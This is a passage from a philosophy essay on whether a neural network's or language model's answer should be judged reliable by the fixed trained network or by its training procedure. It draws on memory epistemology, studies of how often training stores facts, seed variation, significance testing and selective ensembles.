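### Which runs to include

Including training in the method doesn't by itself make other seeds relevant, since we could keep the actual seed and change only the newspaper reports. But training can amplify tiny changes, as Summers and Dinneen found for image classifiers. If language models are equally unstable, changing a few reports would have much the same effect as changing the seed. In that case, the network that would have existed if Hale had won is effectively a new draw from the training procedure, and whether it would have learned "Hale" depends on how often the procedure stores such facts.

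So although sensitivity hardly depended on the seed for photographs, it can for stored facts. Suppose that a run which doesn't store the result names each candidate half the time:

| Runs that store the result | Runs that correctly answer "Ruiz" | Runs that would answer "Ruiz" if Hale had won | Correct answers that come from storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 55% | 45% | 18.2% |

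When 95% of training runs store the result, the model would almost certainly have answered "Hale" if Hale had won. When only 10% do, the training procedure is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

But suppose this network is one of the 10% that stored the result. A person who happens to see a headline knows who won, even if she usually ignores the news. We don't hold it against her that on other days she would have missed the headline and guessed. By the same reasoning, the network's method could be recalling a result that training stored. That method includes the path from the election through the training text to the weights, but excludes runs that stored nothing and guessed. It is broader than the trained network and narrower than the training procedure. I think it is the most natural candidate for stored facts.

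Lyons gives some support for separating recall from other ways of reaching the same answer. He mentions that people seem to read words aloud either by looking up the whole word in memory or by applying rules that turn letters into sounds, and psychologists treat these as different processes. Similarly, a model could answer "Ruiz" because it stored the election result, or because it inferred the answer from the fact that Ruiz was already mayor and sitting mayors usually win. That inference would have given "Ruiz" even if Hale had won, so the belief would be insensitive on both views of the method.

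Counting training as part of the method helps only with facts that were settled before the developers collected the text. If someone asks whether Ruiz is still mayor, the model may correctly answer yes, but it would also have answered yes if she had resigned last week. Human memory has the same weakness, which people usually deal with by checking.

### What memory preserves

Epistemologists face a similar choice about people. Lyons notes that remembering could be a process that begins when the person first forms and stores the belief, or one that covers only the recent part.

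Senor (2017), in *Preservation and generation*, defends preservationism, the view that a memory belief's justification generally depends on how well justified the belief was when the person first formed it. If one voter read an election result in a careful newspaper and another believed it from wishful thinking, both may remember it equally well ten years later. Preservationists can explain why only the first voter is justified. If only the recent part of the process counted, it would be hard to find any difference between them.

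For a model, the belief's original justification would presumably come from the training text. A model that learned the result from newspapers would have a better justified belief than one that learned it from a forum where Ruiz's supporters declared victory before the count. Both models would output the same name, so testing them on this question wouldn't reveal the difference.

It is harder to say when the model first formed the belief. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026), Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into a model's training text at intervals. The model learned them gradually, gaining something from each exposure and then losing part of that gain. So there may have been no moment during training when the model came to believe that Ruiz had won, in which case its memory has no original standing to preserve.

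The main objection to preservationism is that people can have justified memory beliefs that they didn't hold before. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* that memory can generate justification and even knowledge. One of her cases involves a person who perceives a fact while attending to something else. A driver, for example, might pass a closed bakery while watching the traffic. She forms no belief about the bakery, but when her husband asks that evening whether it was open, she recalls the dark windows and realises that it wasn't. Her belief seems justified, even though she first formed it by remembering.

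Senor (2007) replies in *Preserving Preservationism* that Lackey's counterexamples aren't compelling. A preservationist could say that the driver in the bakery case already had a justification from what she saw but hadn't yet used it to form a belief. *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) agrees with Lackey's conclusion but disagrees with some of the defences philosophers have given for it.

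A language model resembles the driver more than the voter. It processed text about the election during training without forming a belief about the winner at any particular moment, and perhaps it forms one only when someone asks. On a strict preservationist view, this belief has no earlier belief from which to inherit justification. If memory can generate justification, the belief may be justified anyway.

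But Lackey's case doesn't support the fixed-network view. The driver's belief is justified partly because she really saw the dark windows. If she had imagined them, the same recollection would give her belief much less justification. So one can reject preservationism and still count the original experience as part of the process, which for a model means including the training text.

Michaelian (2011), *Generative memory*, starts from psychological research on constructive memory, in which people build a recollection partly from other material instead of replaying a recording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* finds insufficient evidence that this makes memory unreliable, and describes episodic memory (memory of events) as generative "but not in general at the cost of truth". Whether the same is true of a language model is an empirical question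 that depends on how often the model has enough stored information to build on.

### How often training stores a fact

How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects whether a language model answers questions about it correctly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question. For the question of where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model in the BLOOM family, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

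Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To check this, the researchers measured how well people answered another set of questions when given the necessary text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for the models.

They also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the whole collection, and trained a second model with 4.8 billion weights. This comes close to the counterfactual in the election example. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. The experiment shows that common facts reach the weights through the documents about them. But it removed the facts instead of reversing them, so we have to infer that a model would have learned "Hale" from reports of Hale's victory.

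Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that the number of relevant documents for each question was strongly correlated between them, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. For stored facts, training on fresh web data may therefore be much like training on fixed data, at least in how often each fact appears.

The percentages are for models from 2022, but later work also finds that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall at several points in the training of OLMo, an openly documented language model.

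Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled how often each fact appeared in training. They wrote short biographies of 20,000 invented people and mixed them into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Small models trained on this mixture rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances.

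Lu and Zhang mainly studied numerical precision. Training with numbers rounded to 4 bits instead of 16 changed the loss on held-out web text by only about 2%, but the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Their recall of facts that appeared 32 times was 17 percentage points lower. How well a training procedure stores moderately rare facts can therefore depend on a detail that barely affects validation loss.

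The wording of the training text matters too. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Allen-Zhu and Li raised the share of biographical facts a model memorised from 9.7% to 96.6% by adding paraphrases, though studies disagree about the benefits of paraphrasing. A model may learn a mayoral election result more easily if many newspapers report it in their own words than if the same number print an identical sentence.

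Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. They also give a statistical reason to expect mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

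The reasoning resembles Valiant's example of drawing marbles from an urn. If many types of marble have turned up only once so far, there are probably many others that haven't turned up at all. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear once in the training data is a guide to the share that never appear. A model can't work out a missing birthday from a pattern, but if it answers anyway, it will occasionally be right. Its luck has little to do with what models trained from other seeds would answer, because the information wasn't available in any training run.

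Models can also lose stored facts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout training, including some that appear more than a thousand times. The loss can be severe when developers add facts one after another. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model twenty invented facts in sequence. By the end, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen if the training text had repeated each statement, and 36.8% if the text had used varied examples. A preservationist account of models has to include these later stages of training, because a model can lose a well-founded belief before anyone asks about it.

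### Whether different runs store the same facts

These studies show how often training stores facts of a certain kind in the weights. But if the method is the training procedure, we need to know how many runs would have stored the particular result about Ruiz to judge the answer. Suppose training stores half of all facts that appear in the data with a given frequency. Every run might store the same half, in which case the seed is irrelevant, or each run might store a different half.

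Lu and Zhang trained six models from different initial weights for their main comparisons, but they report average recall, which would be the same in both cases. Van der Wal and colleagues' finding of moderate agreement between seeds on science questions is more relevant. But some of those questions can be answered by reasoning or elimination, and the models were small.

The most informative experiment is in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). Researchers collected 151,598 passages that a model with 1.6 billion weights could complete word for word, deleted exact copies of them from the training text, and trained the model again from scratch five times. The new models could still complete many of the passages because near copies remained.

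| | Share of the passages |
|---|---|
| Completed by each run | 39.6% to 43.6% |
| Completed by both of the first two runs | 32.7% |
| Completed by all five runs | 22.5% |

If the runs had been independent, only about 1.2% of the passages would have been completed by all five. Whether a model can complete a passage therefore depends a good deal on the text. But of the passages that the first run completed, only 56% were also completed by every other run of the same procedure.

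Reproducing a passage is harder than recalling a fact, because a single wrong word makes the completion fail. When the researchers allowed differences of up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), the first run's share rose from 40% to 61%, so some of the disagreement between runs may be about wording that doesn't matter. Many of the passages were also website boilerplate, which is a poor guide to how models store election results.

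If "the training procedure" covers any standard way of building a language model, much of what one network has stored may be missing from others trained by the same procedure. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares three families of models, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3. Models within a family memorised a consistent set of examples, but the three families had no memorised examples in common.

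Plausibly, nearly every training run stores the winner of a presidential election and almost none stores a result that appeared once in a local newspaper. The seed should matter most for facts between these extremes, perhaps such as who is mayor of a medium-sized town. None of these experiments measures where that middle range lies for a large model, or how many facts fall into it.

### When the model looks the answer up

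Suppose the chatbot can search the web and finds the town's official results before answering. The information now takes a path much like the cow's:

election result → web page → *x* → answer

The page is part of the input, so we can keep the weights fixed and ask what would have happened if Hale had won. The page would have named Hale as the winner, and the same network would have reported that. So this belief is sensitive on the fixed-network view, and we don't need to consider the training procedure to show it.

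The choice between the two views also matters less when the model searches for the answer. Most runs of a modern training procedure could presumably read a clearly written page and repeat the name on it, even if only some had stored the result. The method's reliability depends more on whether the search finds a good page. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made it less dependent on how often a fact appeared in training. Some dependence remained because the retrieval systems did slightly worse on facts with few relevant documents.

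But a model that searches may already have the answer stored. The subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the question of whether search agents are searching or "just verifying what they already know". To prevent answers from memory, the test uses obscure facts that nobody could have determined from information more than 90 days old. A high score on older and better-known facts could come from search, memory, or both.

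For a single answer, researchers could keep the weights fixed and replace the web page with one that names Hale. If the model then answers "Hale", its original answer depended on the page. If it still answers "Ruiz", the search made little difference and the method was mainly recall, even though the chatbot linked to the page. If the model notices the conflict and searches again, its method includes some checking of one source against the other.

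The person who asked the question usually can't run this test. If she trusts the chatbot, her method covers answers from memory, answers from web pages and guesses, which may differ greatly in reliability. She can narrow her method by opening the link and reading the result. Her belief that Ruiz won then rests on the town's records, and it no longer matters whether the model had stored the name.

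## When do researchers assess a model, and when a training procedure?

Machine learning researchers assess a trained model when that same model will give the later answers, and a training procedure when someone will use it to train new models. Their experiments show that a good result for one can be poor evidence about the other. But this practice does little to settle whether the model or the procedure is the belief-forming method behind a particular answer. Developers can change how much the results depend on the random seed by training several networks and then selecting or combining them.

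### Blood cells and junk mail

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes a classifier, which assigns inputs to classes, from a learning algorithm, which constructs a classifier from labelled examples. In his first example, a company trains a classifier to identify blood cells and sells it as part of an instrument, so the company wants the most accurate classifier it can find. In his second, a company sells an email program that keeps updating its junk-mail filter from the messages its user flags, so the company has to choose the best learning algorithm.

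The zoologist who keeps one tested copy of the animal app is like the buyer of the instrument. The tourist, whose app gets a new network every month, is more like the email user.

With plenty of labelled data, a company can measure a classifier's accuracy directly on examples kept out of training. This works however the classifier was made, and Dietterich notes that someone could have made it by interviewing an expert. When data is scarce, researchers often estimate the average accuracy of the classifiers a training algorithm produces and use that to predict the accuracy of the one they have. An insurer might similarly set a new driver's premium from the average for her age group, then rely on her own record once she has one.

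This slightly favours the fixed-network view, since the procedure's average is only a substitute for measuring the classifier. But in the cow example, until someone tested the developers' network on photographs of animals in odd places, the procedure's 30.8% would have been the best available estimate.

Comparing two learning algorithms is harder than comparing two classifiers, because the result can depend on the training examples and on randomness inside the algorithm, such as a network's starting weights. If researchers can run each algorithm only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the test examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong. With *a* for the number that only the first gets wrong and *b* for the number that only the second gets wrong, the test calculates

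(|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

and counts the difference as statistically significant if the result is above about 3.84. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 25, the result is 5.6. Nothing in the formula reflects what other training runs would have produced, so Dietterich advises using it to compare algorithms only if one believes that this variation is small. For algorithms that researchers can run ten times, he recommends a test that splits the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other.

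In Dietterich's experiments, McNemar's test rarely gave a false positive when two algorithms were equally good. But he used only a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbour classifier, neither of which starts from random weights.

### Comparing a procedure with itself

Neural networks give much worse results. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained 100,000 networks on each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in a text. The networks for each task differed only in their random numbers. They randomly assigned half of these networks to an imaginary "approach A" and half to a rival, then compared pairs of networks with a standard significance test.

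A significance test with a 5% threshold should find a difference between two identical approaches about 5% of the time. It found a difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. On the event detection task, two networks could differ by as much as nine points on a 100-point scale.

The significance test only checks whether one network is better than another, so it's a mistake to infer from it that the better network came from a better procedure. Suppose procedure A produces a sound-feature network in 30% of runs and procedure B in 60%. If developers run each procedure once and test the two networks on many atypical photographs, A's network will be clearly better 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). In those cases, the test ranks the networks correctly, but anyone who uses it to rank the procedures will choose the worse one.

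Many researchers train a network several times and report only the run that scores best on a development set, a separate collection of labelled examples. Reimers and Gurevych found that this helped only slightly. When they compared the best of 50 runs with the best of another 50, they still found significant differences in 9% to 29% of cases. Two networks that would score 80% and 76% on unlimited data might both score 78% on the development set by chance. The correlation between development and test scores never exceeded about 0.42.

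They recommend training each approach at least six times and comparing the full score distributions. With 25 runs of each approach, the rate of false differences fell to about 5%.

Even with enough runs, "the better procedure" can mean the one with the higher average score or the one more likely to produce the better network. Suppose one procedure always yields a network that scores 80%, while another yields one that scores 82% nine times out of ten and 20% otherwise. The second usually produces the better network, but its average is only 75.8%. Anyone who holds the training-procedure view needs to specify which of these matters. So far, reliability on this view has meant the average score, so rare bad runs count heavily even against the labels of a network that turned out well.

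### One BERT or twenty-five

The same confusion can affect a whole field if researchers all study one model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that most published results about pre-trained language models come from a small number of released copies. A finding about one copy, which the paper calls an artifact, may not hold for the training procedure that produced it.

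Researchers trained and released 25 new versions of BERT that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The original BERT was better than all 25 at judging whether two questions are duplicates, but worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. These differences in performance may not be due to chance alone, because the researchers did not have the exact original training data and changed some training settings.

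For claims about the procedure, Sellam and colleagues recommend estimating the average performance over all seeds and how uncertain that estimate is. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples from both the training runs and the test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. If the averages vary a lot, the estimate is uncertain. To find out whether a change to training helps, researchers can pair each altered network with an unaltered one from the same seed. The method cannot measure variation between seeds from a single run, because every sample would contain that same run.

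Several of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed earlier, including those by van der Wal and colleagues and by Lu and Zhang, do use multiple seeds. But they used small models and their sole purpose was to study training, so they are weak evidence of how most evaluations report seeds.

Outside evaluators of a commercial chatbot can't retrain it. They can ask each question many times and report how much the scores vary between "runs", but this variation comes from randomly sampling one model's answers, so they can't use it to infer how a model trained with another seed would have scored.

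### Whether the question decides the method

These practices seem to support the idea that the right method depends on the question, as in Heller's contextualism about process types. One objection is that a convention for reporting results doesn't determine what someone's belief-forming method is. A hospital that uses the blood-cell instrument could commission one study of its classifier and another of the company's training procedure. Both could be accurate, but the hospital's choice of study doesn't make a doctor's belief that a cell is abnormal justified or unjustified. Limits on computing also influence what researchers measure. Dietterich recommends one test for algorithms that researchers can run ten times and another for those they can run only once, and the amount of computing available surely doesn't change how the doctor formed her belief.

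The difference between the two products is more than a convention, however. The same classifier will identify the hospital's next thousand cells, whereas several different classifiers may sort the email user's next thousand messages. If a user's method is whatever she keeps relying on, that is a reason to define the email user's method more broadly than a single classifier. But only one classifier sorted today's message, and we still need a reason to count next month's classifier when judging today's belief. For the network's own belief, there may be no user whose continued reliance could settle how broadly to define the method.

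A contextualist can answer the hospital objection by denying that there is a single fact, independent of the conversation, about whether the doctor's belief is justified. Statistical practice is compatible with that answer but gives it little support. Dietterich, Reimers and Gurevych, and Sellam and colleagues all ask which general claims a set of test scores supports. Someone who believes that every answer comes from exactly one method could accept all their advice.

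### Choosing one network from ten

Suppose the developers in the cow example train ten networks, instead of the 13 considered earlier, and keep one that passes a test on atypical photographs. They end up with a sound-feature network 97.2% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the procedure's accuracy on such photographs is

(0.972 × 0.98) + (0.028 × 0.02) ≈ 95.3%,

compared with 30.8% for a single run.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so each has a 30% chance of relying on shape regardless of the others. Suppose instead that the training data determined which feature a network relies on, with three data sets in ten leading every seed to shape and the rest leading every seed to grass. Ten runs on one data set would then all rely on the same feature, and selecting among them would leave the accuracy at 30.8%.

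It also assumes that the test always identifies a sound-feature network when there is one. That is nearly true if the developers use a few dozen atypical photographs, since one kind of network gets 98% of them right and the other gets 2%. Reimers and Gurevych found weak correlations, which show how easily selection can fail, but their networks differed much less than these do and so were harder to rank.

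On the training-procedure view, selection also makes justification depend on how many runs the developers planned. With nine runs instead of ten, the accuracy on atypical photographs would be 94.1%. Suppose that a method must be at least 95% reliable to justify a label, and that the first network the developers train relies on shape and ends up in the app. Its label for the cow on the beach would be justified if they had planned ten runs but not if they had planned nine.

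A defender could compare the extra runs to a reserve parachute, which makes a jump safer even if it is never opened. I find this convincing about the developers, whose plan was better with ten runs. I find it less convincing about the label, because a reserve parachute doesn't improve the main one.

### Letting the networks vote

The developers could instead keep all ten networks as an ensemble, which outputs the label that gets the most votes. On the fixed-network view, the natural candidate for the method is then the whole ensemble, which always gives the same label for the same photograph.

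Voting across runs makes the most common answer even more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose every sound-feature network labels the beach photograph "cow" and every shortcut network labels it "seal". A single run is right 30% of the time, but a majority of ten networks is right only about 5% of the time. If 70% of runs relied on shape instead, a majority would be right about 85% of the time. So when a training procedure usually goes wrong, voting makes the results worse, but a good test can still select a sound network.

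Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, propose ensembles that abstain when the leading label's margin over the runner-up could easily be due to chance if the two labels were equally common across all possible runs. With a 5% significance threshold and ten networks divided between two labels, at least nine must agree for the ensemble to give an answer. An ensemble of five always abstains at that threshold, because even a unanimous vote would have a 6.25% chance of occurring if the labels were equally common.

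The researchers tested the method on seven datasets, most of them about credit or medicine. When they compared 24 single networks that differed only in their seeds, at least two disagreed about 57% of the test cases in a small German credit dataset. Selective ensembles of ten or more never contradicted each other on any dataset, although they sometimes abstained:

| | German credit data | Other six datasets |
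|---|---|---|
| Abstentions with 10 networks | 29.1% | 2.6% to 5.9% |
| Abstentions with 20 networks | 16.5% | 1.4% to 3.6% |

Abstaining can make a method more reliable by avoiding some false beliefs. On the German data, ensembles of ten that could abstain were right about 81% of the time when they gave a label. Ordinary ensembles of ten, which always answered, were right about 75% of the time.

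The method guarantees that, for any input, a selective ensemble has at most a 5% chance of outputting a label other than the most common one across runs. Black and colleagues note that the most common label can be wrong, and it is wrong for the beach photograph. For that photograph, a selective ensemble of ten networks would abstain about 85% of the time and output "seal" about 15% of the time. An ensemble of 100 would output "seal" about 98% of the time, and another team that trained 100 networks from different seeds would almost certainly get the same answer. The fixed-network and training-procedure views would therefore have nearly the same implications for this ensemble, including that it is unreliable on such photographs.

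Networks that give the same label may also reach it differently. Black and colleagues measured how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in each input feature. On the German credit data, pairs of networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential features. If the method is the internal computation, as on Lyons's rule, networks from different runs may therefore agree on a label while using different methods. This evidence is not conclusive, because Black and colleagues also prove that a network can be rebuilt to respond to small changes in an almost arbitrary way without changing any of its labels. Two networks may therefore differ in these responses without differing in what determines their labels.

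### Indicators outside the algorithm

Durán's computational reliabilism seems to offer a way to judge a network's answers without examining its internal computation. It treats an algorithm as reliable on the basis of "reliability indicators" external to it. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán groups these indicators under technical robustness, scientific practice and the social process by which communities accept or reject results.

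Many of the indicators concern development, such as how people collected and curated the data, which architecture they chose, whether similar programs succeeded before, and what experts contributed. The definition in *Beyond transparency* requires a reliable algorithm to have been "specified, coded, and maintained" with the help of such indicators. Other indicators concern the finished model. Validation, for example, compares a medical system's predictions with records of earlier patients. Scientists can also check a single output against what they already know, as they did when an AI system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19.

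Grote and colleagues divide the theory's safeguards differently, into those that focus on the model (such as validation and robustness tests) and those that concern its social and technical setting (such as expert trust). They worry that the second group depends on a well-ordered field with settled standards for using models, because machine learning often disrupts those standards.

For the choice between network and procedure, we can ask which indicators would differ between a sound-feature network and a shortcut network from the same procedure:

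| Indicator | What it examines | Does it separate the two networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection, choice of architecture, past success of similar programs | Development | No |
| Validation on typical photographs | The network's outputs | No |
| Tests on unusual photographs | The network's outputs | Yes |
| Checking one label against other knowledge | A single output | Yes, if the checker can tell what the animal is |

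The theory resembles the training-procedure view in that most of these indicators would support both networks equally. But an indicator can be evidence that an algorithm is reliable without being what makes it reliable. For example, a thermometer's brand is a good reason to trust it, although its accuracy depends on the individual instrument. Durán's definition still requires true outputs most of the time, and it doesn't specify whether other seeds count.

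One of Durán's main examples used retraining as a check. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come only from fitting noise. They also retrained the weights in every layer with the correct labels, and accuracy stayed high.

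These checks test the training procedure as well as one trained network, and the result seemed stable. Durán still denies that the system's output justifies believing that someone is a criminal, because the system has no connection to established knowledge about crime. He also doubts that it would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If it didn't, the retrained networks probably relied on the same accidental features of the original photographs, and comparing seeds would not have exposed the problem.
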